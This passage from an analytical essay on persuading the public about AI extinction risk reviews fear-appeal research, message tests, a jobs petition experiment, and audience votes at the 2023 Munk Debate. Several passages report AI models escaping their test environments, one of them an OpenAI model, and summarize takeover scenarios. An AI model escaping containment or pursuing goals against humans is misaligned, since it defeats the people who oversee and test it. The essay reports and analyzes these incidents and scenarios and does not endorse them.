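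A much larger experiment, *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A doom-and-gloom text increased willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12%, more than any other approach, but it reduced the effort people put into a tedious task that funded the planting of real trees. Something similar may have happened with AI, since Coxon's thread spread very widely but voters' priorities hardly changed. If so, counting views is a poor way to judge whether a warning has worked.

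### One warning with and without a request

Suppose a campaigner tells a stranger:

> Companies are building AI that will be smarter than all of us. They don't know how to control it, and it could kill everyone on Earth within ten years.

Another campaigner says the same thing and continues:

> Governments can stop this. The biggest AI systems need huge data centers, full of chips that only a few companies can make, so inspectors could find them. Your senator votes next week on a bill to start those inspections. Here is the office's number. A call takes two minutes, and the staff count every call.

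The table applies Witte's model to a listener who believes what each campaigner says.

| What the listener judges | Warning alone | Warning with a request |
|---|---|---|
| How bad would it be? | Everyone dies | The same |
| Could it happen to me? | Yes, within ten years | The same |
| Is there a response that would work? | None mentioned | Inspecting the few places where it could be built |
| Could I help bring it about? | No way mentioned | Yes, with one call |
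| What the model predicts | Avoidance, denial or distrust of the speaker | A better chance of a call |

Adding the request doesn't make the danger sound smaller, so the message is no less honest. It also asks the listener to act only once, and in Tannenbaum and colleagues' review, fear appeals worked better when they recommended one-time rather than repeated actions. The rest of the message won't help persuade a listener who doesn't believe the first two sentences, unless a practical proposal makes the speaker sound more sensible.

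The weak point is the listener's belief that inspections would work and that a call matters. This problem is acute for MIRI, because no listener can bring about the worldwide shutdown that would meet the danger as MIRI sees it. MIRI's less dramatic request, an "off-switch", is more concrete and gives officials something to work on. MIRI wants governments and AI companies to set up the agreements and the controls on computing power that they would need to halt dangerous development if they ever decided to. For everyone else, MIRI suggests talking to friends and family and voting with the risk in mind. Anybody can do those things, but many people will doubt that they accomplish much against a machine that could kill everyone.

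So listeners tend to be unable to meet a demand that matches the danger, while anything they can do tends to look too small for it. That mismatch is roughly what Soares found fishy about SB 1047. The second campaigner partly avoids the problem by presenting a small action as a step toward a large one. This would work even better if the campaigner could name a vote that callers had changed.

### Two tests on AI

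Researchers have also tested frightening texts about AI directly, although neither of the following studies varied whether readers got something to do.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Each then read one of four passages and rated the statements again. One passage was a sober account of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook. Another was a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The other two were computer scientist Bill Joy's older warning about several technologies and a neutral *WIRED* article that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor extinction.

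Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. The vivid scenario and the neutral article had similar effects. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing. One respondent complained that the reading contained no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

This is weak evidence that vividness makes no difference. Only 87 experts continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage. A comparison between two groups of that size would usually miss any difference smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly twice the average effect in Tannenbaum and colleagues' review. Asking everyone the same questions beforehand helps, but probably not enough. Experts also have more settled opinions about AI than most people, so the general public might react differently.

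In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, published in June 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what ordinary Americans think of it. They found that it made little or no immediate difference. To check that a text could change anyone's views in one sitting, they gave another group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks. One excerpt compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. The analysis covered 97 readers, all of whom had passed a comprehension test.

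Afterward, readers had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with a Bayes factor, which compares how well the results fit a real change with how well they fit no change. The results fitted a change about 147,000 times better. Readers also lost confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of about 37. Their views on who is to blame for harms and on whether AI will replace human workers stayed much the same. The results were inconclusive about whether readers changed their views on the possibility of humans losing control of AI, which is central to the extinction argument.

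The first result is the most trustworthy, because readers answered the same question before and after. For safety testing and loss of control, the researchers asked different questions before and after, always in the same order, so the wording could explain some of the apparent change. They also didn't compare the Doomsday readers with the other groups or check whether the effects lasted until the next day.

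The loss of confidence in testing deserves more attention than the paper gives it, because testing is one of the responses that people might hope would work. If the packet made readers both more worried and less hopeful about testing, it pushed them toward the combination that Witte expected to end in denial. Hou and colleagues didn't measure denial or whether readers wanted to act afterwards, so we don't know whether that happened. Giving half the readers the same packet with a concrete request at the end would be a simple way to find out.

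### *The Day After*

On November 20, 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear missiles destroy Kansas City and the survivors in a nearby town sicken and die. Few frightening messages have reached so many people at once, and most of the viewers were not looking for information about arms control.

Researchers expected *The Day After* to have a large effect and were ready to measure it. *Before and After "The Day After"* (1986), by Adams and colleagues, compared national telephone surveys from just before and just after the broadcast and found almost no change in political attitudes. French and Van Hoorn titled their reassessment *Half a Nation Saw Nuclear War and Nobody Blinked?* (1986). Schofield and Pavelchak studied viewers in more detail and found that people who had seen the film thought more about nuclear war and were more inclined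 to act to prevent it. These studies suggest that the film mostly affected how much people thought about nuclear war and had little effect on which policies they supported, although Trippenbach and colleagues credit it with affecting public opinion.

Opinions had little room to change, because nearly everyone already knew about nuclear weapons and feared them, and large majorities told pollsters they wanted both superpowers to freeze their arsenals. A film about AI with an equally large audience could do more, because more people have yet to hear the argument or take it seriously. But they would also find the argument harder to believe, since they have never seen an AI destroy a city.

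The film also gave viewers nothing in particular to do. Its closing text only expressed the hope that nations and their leaders would find a way to prevent such a war. Viewers who wanted to help could join the freeze campaign, which had drawn huge crowds to New York's Central Park the year before. AI safety groups have nothing on that scale to offer newly frightened viewers, since the march in London drew 300 people.

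Ronald Reagan saw the film at Camp David a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". In 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. Nobody can say how much the film contributed, because Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years and had many other reasons to negotiate. If it did change policy, it may have done so mainly through him, since he was one of the very few viewers with the power to change it.

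## Starting from harms people already see

Many people know someone who fears losing work to AI, and some parents have watched a child confide in a chatbot, but nobody has seen an AI destroy a city. Some campaigners therefore want to begin with job losses, risks to children and other harms that already seem real, and to raise extinction later or not at all. People tend to say they find these messages more compelling, but it is much less clear whether the messages get anyone to act or lead people who worry about these harms to worry about extinction too.

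### The case for nearer harms

Trippenbach and colleagues argue at length for starting from harms people already see. Besides the three barriers that they think block warnings about extinction, they point out that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, which favors nearer harms. A teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot comes to mind easily, whereas nobody can remember a takeover by superintelligence.

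In their 2025 survey of five countries, 57% of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. About as many are concerned about losing control of AI. If nearer harms have an advantage, it is probably that they connect to things people already rank as important, such as unemployment and mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues think most people see AI as one part of a system that makes life less secure. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) describes a similar mood, with 64% of Americans saying things are rigged for the elite, an existing complaint that campaigners can start from.

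The strategy then relies on laws prompted by everyday harms to reduce the risk of catastrophe as well, so voters would not have to believe in extinction risk to support them. Outrage over suicides linked to chatbots could push legislators to require safety tests before release and independent audits, make companies liable for harm, and protect whistleblowers. An agency that tests chatbots for danger to children would already have some of the staff and legal powers it needed to test more capable systems for more serious dangers.

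Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to environmental policy, where separate concerns about air quality, biodiversity and energy security grew into a single agenda. They admit that the same might not happen with AI, and that politicians could stop at age limits for chatbots. Their comparison gives some reason to expect politicians to stop early, since rich countries cleaned up their air and rivers long before they did much about climate change, the more distant danger.

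They would also start with people who are already engaged. Their two target groups together make up about 51 million people in the five countries. The "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI heavily, fear for their own white-collar jobs and protest more than average. The "World Guardians" are older and richer, vote and sign petitions, and worry more about society than about themselves. The plan would give active citizens another cause, and it would reach the indifferent only if those citizens then made that cause hard to ignore.

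### A test of 18 messages

On October 20 and 21, 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each.

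Researchers call this method MaxDiff. Suppose 100 people see the same four messages, and a message's score is the number of people who pick it as most compelling minus the number who pick it as least compelling. An invented result might look like this:

| Message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could take your job | 40 | 15 | +25 |
| Chatbots can harm your children | 30 | 10 | +20 |
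| AI will make the rich richer | 10 | 30 | −20 |
| AI could kill everyone | 20 | 45 | −25 |

MaxDiff is useful because it makes people choose among the messages. On an ordinary rating scale, many would call all four important, and the researcher would learn little.

In the real test, messages about jobs and children scored best and messages about existential risk scored worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The messages about children also varied least in their scores, so poor wording probably does less harm when a campaigner talks about children.

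That is decent evidence about which theme to put on a leaflet with room for only one, but weaker evidence against mentioning extinction at all. MaxDiff scores are relative, so some theme has to come last even if every message works. The scores in the example would be the same whether all 100 people found all four messages alarming or dull. The scores also hide minority preferences. In the example, extinction is the first choice of twice as many people as inequality, so it might be better for recruiting a small, committed group.

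Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that left its user unsure what was real, scored so badly that it pulled the mental health average from about zero to below zero. Better sentences about extinction might also have raised that theme's score, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme generally mattered more than style.

The test also took place eleven months before Coxon's resignation. A claim that sounded far-fetched in October 2025 may sound less so now that people inside the companies have endorsed it. Repeating the survey would be fairly cheap and would show whether the ranking still holds.

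The most important limitation is that respondents only said what would move them to act. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups give a reason to doubt those answers about jobs, their best-performing theme. Participants cared a lot about work but rarely connected it to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position.

### A warning about jobs and a real petition

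*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that did measure action. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024. Some read a statement by a fictitious politician, who warned that automation and AI would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions and promised to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one or nothing. Everyone could then choose among three petitions and, at the end of the survey, follow a link to sign the actual petition on Change.org.

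The warning raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64% among those who read nothing. But it had no significant effect on whether people said they would sign a petition, and the other two statements made people slightly less willing to sign. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the respondents again a couple of months later, they found no remaining differences in policy views. The US presidential election and the collapse of the German government that autumn also competed for people's attention.

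Across all the groups, almost 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition, and about 3% did. Part of the drop is due to the link's placement at the end of a long questionnaire. Even so, message tests that measure only what people say they would do can overstate how many will act.

The experiment didn't test warnings about extinction, so it doesn't show that they would have worked better. But it weakens the idea that jobs are a personal matter in a way that extinction isn't. The warning made people mention job losses more often as a reason for politicians to act, but it didn't make them more afraid of losing their own jobs. Similarly, in a March 2026 survey by Blue Rose Research, 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI, while 56% were concerned that AI would cost them or a relative a job within a year. Many people apparently expect AI unemployment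 to happen mostly to others.

### Present problems first, then a real incident

A campaigner who starts with jobs and wants to raise extinction eventually has to know how to move from one to the other. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) offers the most practical advice on this. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to record their moment-by-moment reactions as they listen to a script. Engagious held two rounds in July and August 2026, with focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

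The first script relied on the warnings from company leaders that conservatives did not find convincing. Between the rounds, more details emerged about the OpenAI model's escape from its test environment, and Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the escape. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in the first round now seemed possible to conservatives as well as liberals.

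Engagious recommends presenting the subject in this order:

1. Present problems, including jobs, data centers, harm to children, loss of privacy and the sense that AI is dehumanizing.
2. The escape, as an example of a problem that is just emerging.
3. Future catastrophes, starting with people who use AI to cause mass harm or seize control, and ending with AI that threatens humanity by itself.
4. Specific remedies, such as government testing, compulsory reports of dangerous incidents and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis.

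The remedies come last, so people hear about a response soon after they hear about the threat, which fits the research on fear. Being specific also helped, since conservatives disliked the idea of "more regulation" but grudgingly accepted particular measures. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. That is encouraging for campaigners, because the objection about China seemed to split respondents in September.

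The claim that AI makes people dumber did not persuade participants, because those who used AI did not feel any dumber. Participants responded to the second script's admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood by naming films and *Star Trek* episodes. Engagious thinks this gave them a familiar reference point, so a speaker may do better to bring up *Terminator* than to avoid it.

These were focus groups, though, and Engagious reports neither how many people took part nor their dial scores. Participants heard one another's reactions and gave the script far more attention than they would give a leaflet. The second script differed from the first in several ways, including the remark about Hollywood, so the incident may not be the only reason it did better. Engagious had decided to start with present problems before the research began, and it describes no test of any other order. The groups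 therefore provide some evidence for using a real example, but very little for talking about jobs first.

The emphasis on a real example fits the public reaction to Coxon's warning a few weeks later. But the advice is awkward for campaign planners, who can't schedule an incident and shouldn't want one.

### Whether one worry crowds out the other

People who work on present harms such as bias and misinformation have long complained that talk of extinction distracts from them. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly American and some British. Participants either read five headlines with short introductions on one topic (extinction, present harms or AI's benefits) or read nothing. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the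 later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. The larger third experiment found no such drop. People thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, whatever they had read.

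This is good evidence against the distraction complaint, at least for ordinary readers in the minutes after they see a headline. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says public debate should not be "either-or". Concern about extinction could still take money or politicians' time away from other problems, which a survey of readers can't detect.

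The finding also gives campaigners on jobs or children one less reason to keep quiet about extinction, because mentioning it probably won't make listeners care less about the original subject. But the near-harms strategy needs concern about present harms to lead to concern about catastrophe, which Hoes and Gilardi did not set out to test. When Clearer Thinking asked people about 16 concerns, from job losses to plagiarism, a single underlying factor explained much of the variation, so people who worried about one tended to worry about the rest. That could be because one worry leads to another, or because some people are simply more anxious about AI than others.

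Two informal reports suggest that campaigners may be able to raise extinction risk directly, without starting from more familiar harms. For *101 Humans of New York on the Risks of AI*, the surveyor and two friends questioned people at their doors and in parks around New York and New Jersey. Almost everyone worried that superhuman AI would become too powerful to control, and only two of the 96 people with an opinion wanted companies to develop it under current rules or as fast as possible. The survey included only people who agreed to talk, and the wording of one question confused many of them. Their answers also show only that people will express this worry when asked, which the national polls had already established.

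*Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk* comes closer to testing persuasion. Its author had done about 160 hours of political canvassing since 2020 and was canvassing in New York for Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who campaigned on AI safety. About 90% of the voters who talked to the canvasser stayed for the whole conversation, even though it included phrases such as "we could lose control over it". This was unusual because canvassers normally start from whatever the voter cares about.

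The canvasser avoided saying that everyone might die soon, expecting it to demotivate people, and recommends the approach mainly for college-educated voters. One reader added that people take job worries more seriously. Another suspected that voters took "loss of control" to mean companies and governments using AI in ways ordinary people can't influence, in which case voters who agreed with the canvasser had a different concern in mind.

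### Making a distant risk feel close

A different approach is to keep the distant risk and make it feel personal. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives in a possible future. It asks about a person's circumstances, invents an opening, and suggests the next few words whenever the writer pauses. Both experiments were about topics other than the dangers of AI. One, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding, which in the story left the writer waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist. The other, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites.

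In both experiments, the risk felt closer to people who had spent six or seven minutes writing than to people who had read an expert's story on the subject, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Support for satellite security was also 0.54 standard deviations higher among those who wrote than among those who read the expert's story. Support for science funding was only 0.16 higher, and not reliably higher than among people who had written about something unrelated.

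Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. If they are right, personal stories about AI catastrophe would have worked better before September 2026 than after it, when opinions began to divide by party.

Some participants found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable", and others became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. A story about a family in an AI catastrophe could easily have both problems. The same system could also be abused to make an invented danger feel just as close.

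*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from a climate experiment. American parents read about two versions of 2050, one in which the world had acted on climate change and one in which it hadn't. Some read a factual report, some read AI-written letters from a stranger living in 2050, and some read letters that seemed to come from their own child, using the child's name. Both kinds of letter made parents feel more empathy for people in the future, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or on how many parents gave a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. Using the child's name didn't help.

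The letters also made the good future seem less likely, by 0.30 to 0.42 points on a seven-point scale. Powdthavee and colleagues had not planned that analysis, but the result is worrying because people who think they can't reach the good future have less reason to work for it.

The comparison is imperfect because it covers only the 1,654 parents who read about both futures. Of these, 659 were in the group with the factual report, and 515 and 480 were in the groups with letters. More parents probably gave up on the letters, and those who finished them may have differed from those who finished the report. Still, if a letter from a parent's own child didn't increase donations of 50 cents, making AI risk feel personal may do little by itself to get people to act.

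### Recruiting on one worry for the sake of another

Even if the near-harms strategy worked, it might not be honest. A campaigner who mainly fears extinction might talk to parents only about chatbots. The parents would then give their time and names to a group whose leaders have a different purpose. If those leaders later dropped the rules on chatbots in exchange for inspections of data centers, the parents would rightly feel used.

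Trippenbach and colleagues can fairly reply that they are not proposing to lie. They also published their strategy, which people planning to deceive seldom do. The harms are real, a person can care about both children and extinction, and political coalitions routinely unite people who want the same law for different reasons.

The objection applies to some versions of the strategy more than others. Campaigners avoid it if they would tell recruits who asked what worries them most, and if they would keep working on the recruits' problem even when it no longer helped with their own. Engagious' order meets the objection fairly well, because the listener hears about catastrophe in the same talk. But Engagious also writes of using present-day concerns to build credibility and then "harness that credibility" for catastrophic risks, and a listener who read that might object.

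A hidden motive would also endanger the campaign itself. In September, critics quickly called the warnings a plot by companies or wealthy donors. If a group that campaigned only on jobs turned out to depend on donors who feared extinction, those critics would have a much better example than any they found then.

A campaigner can avoid most of this with one sentence near the start, such as "We think this technology could become far more dangerous, and it is already hurting children." Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that including it would have little downside.

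### What a jobs movement would ask for

People who join a movement because they fear losing their jobs will want it to protect those jobs. When Blue Rose Research asked what the government should do about losses caused by AI, 54% wanted it to make sure there were new jobs, 17% wanted direct payments and 15% wanted no intervention. Asked how to pay for a program to protect workers, 49% preferred a tax on the companies that profit most from AI. None of these measures would make a dangerous system safer. The tax might make a halt harder to achieve, because governments and workers would come to depend on the money.

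People worried about jobs and people worried about extinction can agree on slowing AI down, since someone who expects the next generation of AI to replace them has a reason to want it delayed. But a comment on the canvasser's post predicts that a complete stop would cause a recession, which would put the two groups on opposite sides.

The prospects are better for modest safety measures, which voters already support. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, and that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. But these measures lack supporters who will make trouble for politicians who ignore them. A jobs movement could provide that pressure if its leaders also demanded testing and off switches, although they would probably drop those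 demands first in a negotiation.

It is not obvious who would join. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulating it, but support did not differ by occupation. The researchers think this is because fears about jobs are widely shared. It may also mean that workers in the most exposed occupations are no easier to recruit than anyone else.

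If Christiano is right to fear a takeover within three years, there may be no time to build a movement around jobs, win the first laws and then extend them to cover catastrophe. Someone who expects superintelligence in several decades can be more patient.

The movement could also succeed too early. Companies might make chatbots safe for teenagers, and a government might guarantee new work to everyone who loses a job to AI. Most members would then have what they wanted and could reasonably leave, while the companies kept building superintelligence.

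## Whether live events change minds

A live event should be one of the better chances to change what somebody thinks about AI existential risk, because people who buy a ticket to a debate listen for a whole evening, compared with the few seconds people give a leaflet. Oxford-style debates poll the audience before and after, but these votes are hard to interpret as evidence of persuasion, and few of them have been about extinction.

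### The Munk Debate of June 2023

On June 22, 2023, four scientists debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" before a sold-out audience at Toronto's Roy Thomson Hall. The event was one of the Munk Debates, which a Canadian charity has run since 2008. The charity sells tickets to the public, and the side that gains votes during the evening wins.

Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, argued for the motion. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. Bengio and LeCun had shared the Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, with Hinton, so the audience could not decide by siding with the most eminent expert.

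In an interview recorded before the debate and published by The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site, Tegmark described three ways AI could wipe people out. A system might relentlessly pursue a goal that doesn't match ours, much as people have driven species extinct by clearing forests for money. A mass murderer might order an obedient superintelligence to kill as many people as possible. Finally, companies, armies and governments that kept humans in charge might lose out to those that didn't, until people were neither needed nor in control.

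Bengio put more weight on his own uncertainty and on malicious users. He had long thought that human-level AI was far away, but he changed his mind after ChatGPT and GPT-4. He told the audience that superhuman AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years.

LeCun considered safety an ordinary engineering problem. He compared worrying about it in 2023 to demanding safe turbojets in 1930, before anyone had built a turbojet. He expected developers to start with systems much less intelligent than people, improve them gradually and stop if they proved dangerous, as the United States had abandoned nuclear-powered rockets. He also thought that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and gave orangutans as an example. If criminals got powerful AI, he believed, the far more numerous and better-funded good people would have something stronger.

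Much of this depends on developers noticing the danger in time and being willing to stop. LeCun also told The Hub that nobody had built his potential solution to the safety problem, so he couldn't know whether it worked, which makes it a weak basis for the confidence he expressed.

Mitchell went further and argued that AI capable of threatening humanity would not arrive in the foreseeable future. She pointed out that researchers in the 1960s had wrongly thought they were close to matching human intelligence, and that people have often been afraid of new technology. She also argued that a truly intelligent system would understand what people wanted from it. She considered talk of extinction harmful because it drew attention away from misinformation and bias. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments have since made this complaint less plausible.

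Before the speeches, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against. When asked, 92% said the debate might change their minds. The electronic voting system apparently failed at the end, so the organizers asked people to vote later by e-mail.

Accounts of the final result differ. An early account gave the motion 61%, and a blog post, Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, reported a four-point gain for the skeptics. The best available figure comes from the organizers' own results page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), which records a three-point swing to the skeptics, making the final vote about 64% to 36% in favor of the motion. The skeptics won under the rules, although nearly two-thirds of the voters still thought AI was an existential threat.

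### Arguments that missed each other

An AI safety researcher who agreed with Bengio and Tegmark later listed five ways in which the two sides had talked past each other. The first was that they interpreted the motion differently. LeCun saw no existential threat because he expected people to solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge a threat so that they would solve it. Similarly, an outsider can reasonably say that fires seldom destroy whole cities nowadays, but a fire chief, whose work prevents this, still has to treat fire as a serious threat.

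The speakers also drifted into arguing about how soon dangerous AI would arrive and whether language models would lead to it, though the motion mentioned neither. Nobody would deny that a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123 was an existential threat just because it was a century away. At other times, the speakers' real disagreement was about regulation, or about whether AI's present harms deserved more attention. The remaining complaint was that both sides mixed their arguments with hints about what kind of person would believe the other side.

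This makes the vote hard to interpret. Someone who left thinking "this is dangerous, but engineers will probably manage it" could have voted either way, as could someone who feared superintelligence but didn't expect it until 2150. Two people with almost the same beliefs may therefore have voted on opposite sides. Those who voted together may also have disagreed widely, since even LeCun and Mitchell, who argued the same side, disagreed about how close human-level AI was.

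The disagreement between Mitchell and LeCun may have helped the skeptics. One disappointed supporter of the motion suggested that Mitchell's flat dismissal made LeCun look like a moderate between two extremes, whereas Bengio and Tegmark held nearly identical views. A single debate isn't enough to test that guess.

Critics on both sides complained more consistently that the case for danger lacked a mechanism. On the podcast MLST, Tim Scarfe and David Foster found much of the debate speculative and said that Tegmark had given no credible account of how AI would cause extinction. A commenter who took the risk seriously made nearly the same complaint and asked for clear, step-by-step scenarios. But any detailed scenario is unlikely to happen exactly as described, and an opponent can attack its weakest detail. The researcher who wrote about the five misunderstandings preferred a general argument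 for debates. It held that developers are trying to make something like a new intelligent species, that they have no reliable way to check whether it cares about people, and that there may eventually be billions of copies of it, so extinction should at least be considered possible. This argument is harder to attack, but listeners have to imagine for themselves how extinction would happen.

How a speaker handles the other side's points seems to matter too. In the 2016 study *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, Justine Zhang and colleagues analyzed transcripts of Intelligence Squared US debates, which also count votes before and after. Winning teams tended to spend the open discussion pursuing their opponents' points, while losing teams kept promoting their own. The study can't show that this caused the wins, since a team with a better case may find it easier to engage with objections.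 But it suggests a vote partly measures how well people debate. In Toronto, one viewer who doubted the danger thought neither Tegmark nor Mitchell had responded well to opponents, and called Bengio the best of the four.

### What a three-point swing can hide

A few days after the debate, Munk Debates (2023) announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, but that doesn't follow from the result. Three points is the difference between the share of the audience that left one side and the share that joined it, so many more people could have switched in both directions.

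Suppose 1,000 people voted both times, with 670 supporting the motion at the start and 640 at the end. Each row of this table produces that result.

| What happened | Switched to the skeptics | Switched to the motion | Total who switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only supporters changed their minds | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| About 9% of each camp changed their minds | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Many people changed their minds | 200 | 170 | 370 |
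| As many as possible changed their minds | 360 | 330 | 690 |

So anywhere from 3% to 69% of the audience could have switched sides. The last row is absurd because it would require every original skeptic and more than half of the original supporters to have switched. The second and third rows are plausible, given that 92% of the audience said they might change their minds. At least one skeptical viewer who later commented online had moved toward Bengio, because the viewer already knew LeCun's and Mitchell's arguments.

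The second row also shows why a win may be weak evidence of who argued better. Each side persuades the same share of its opponents, but the skeptics gain 30 votes because they have more opponents to persuade. Whenever both sides persuade equal shares, the larger camp shrinks. Equal speaking time adds to this effect, since a minority view gets half of a debate but usually much less than half of the attention outside it. The June 2023 audience had also just seen weeks of headlines about extinction, after the Center for AI Safety's statement in May, so the skeptics probably had more to say that the audience hadn't already heard.

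The e-mailed vote is a separate problem because the people who answered may have differed from those who didn't. If nobody in Toronto had changed their mind, but 50% of the skeptics and only 44% of the others had replied, the motion's share would still have fallen from 67% to 64%. Skeptics who had just enjoyed an upset might well have been a little keener to vote. The error could also run the other way. A show of hands among the small part of the audience sitting behind the stage looked almost tied, so the swing in the hall may have been larger than three points.

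The Munk Debates have reported wrong results before. In 2018 the organizers announced that Steve Bannon had won people over to populism, then blamed a technical error and reported no net change. They also had to correct a 2019 result. A three-point swing is not unusual there either. In the 33 debates with a recorded swing between 2008 and November 2026, the median was six points, and 14 had swings of three points or fewer. Pinker himself won there in 2015 with a two-point swing.

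The result is consistent with a modest success for the skeptics, LeCun and Mitchell, a draw that favored the smaller camp, or no persuasion at all but uneven replies. The organizers could have used numbered ballots to match each person's first vote to their second, which would have shown how many people switched.

### Other debates about AI

Later debates about AI have mostly covered topics other than extinction. In May 2025, 900 people in San Francisco heard four speakers argue over whether the truth will survive artificial intelligence. According to The Free Press' *A Free Press Debate on Artificial Intelligence in San Francisco*, 68% of listeners began as optimists, and the pessimists won by persuading 23% of the audience to switch.

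The 23% figure seems to count people who switched to the pessimists, whereas the three points in Toronto were a net change. If 23% of the whole audience switched, roughly a third of the original optimists changed sides. Some pessimists presumably went the other way, since The Free Press also says that the winners changed more minds than their opponents. The optimists could therefore have finished anywhere from 45% to just under the 68% they started with. Either way, the larger camp shrank, as it had in Toronto. Toronto's organizers didn't say how many people switched, so anyone comparing the two headline numbers would wrongly conclude that one audience was nearly eight times as persuadable as the other.

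Politico's *Playbook PM* reported that a debate at Johns Hopkins University's building in Washington on whether AI will make work obsolete ended with 62% of the audience voting no and 21% voting yes. A closing vote by itself shows only what an audience thinks when it leaves. If 70% had arrived already believing the answer was no, the winning side would have lost support during the debate.

In December 2025, Unmuted, a group that organizes debates, held one on whether states should regulate AI. It let people register as undecided in its polls before and after. That is better than making them pick a side, as the Munk Debates do, because people without a settled view may pick differently an hour later for no particular reason, and the organizers will then count them as converts. Unmuted's organizer warned that the result did not mean the American people had voted for state regulation, but still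 took it as a hint that the federal government should not shut down the discussion with an executive order.

*AI loses a Dallas debate*, by the journalist Ben Smith (2026), describes a debate held in Dallas on September 9, 2026, the day after Coxon resigned. A group called Forum staged it for what Smith calls a hard-right crowd, a few minutes before Trump spoke across town. Joe Allen, who wrote a book against transhumanism, shared the stage with Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist who co-founded the data company Palantir. Smith presents the debate as a sign that conservatives are divided over regulating AI, which is a different question from whether AI could kill everyone.

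Allen did bring up loss of control. He called the programs inside data centers "algorithmic immigrants" and said they had already broken out and invaded other companies, apparently referring to the recent incidents in which AI systems escaped their test environments. The comparison was well chosen for that crowd because it linked an unfamiliar danger to something they already worried about, much as Trippenbach and colleagues recommend doing with jobs and children. But a listener who dislikes the comparison may reject the warning along with it.

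The Dallas result is weak evidence of persuasion. AI can lose a debate before a hostile crowd without anyone changing their mind, and conservatives who are wary of Silicon Valley may have already agreed with Allen when they arrived. The result does suggest that an audience on the right can be receptive to a warning about AI, which is useful to know because conservatives' worry has changed little since 2023.

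### An evening with Nate Soares

The most informative test of a live event on extinction was a talk followed by questions, rather than a debate, at Harvard University on March 11, 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who works on science education in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections gathered from colleagues and people in AI safety. One was that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

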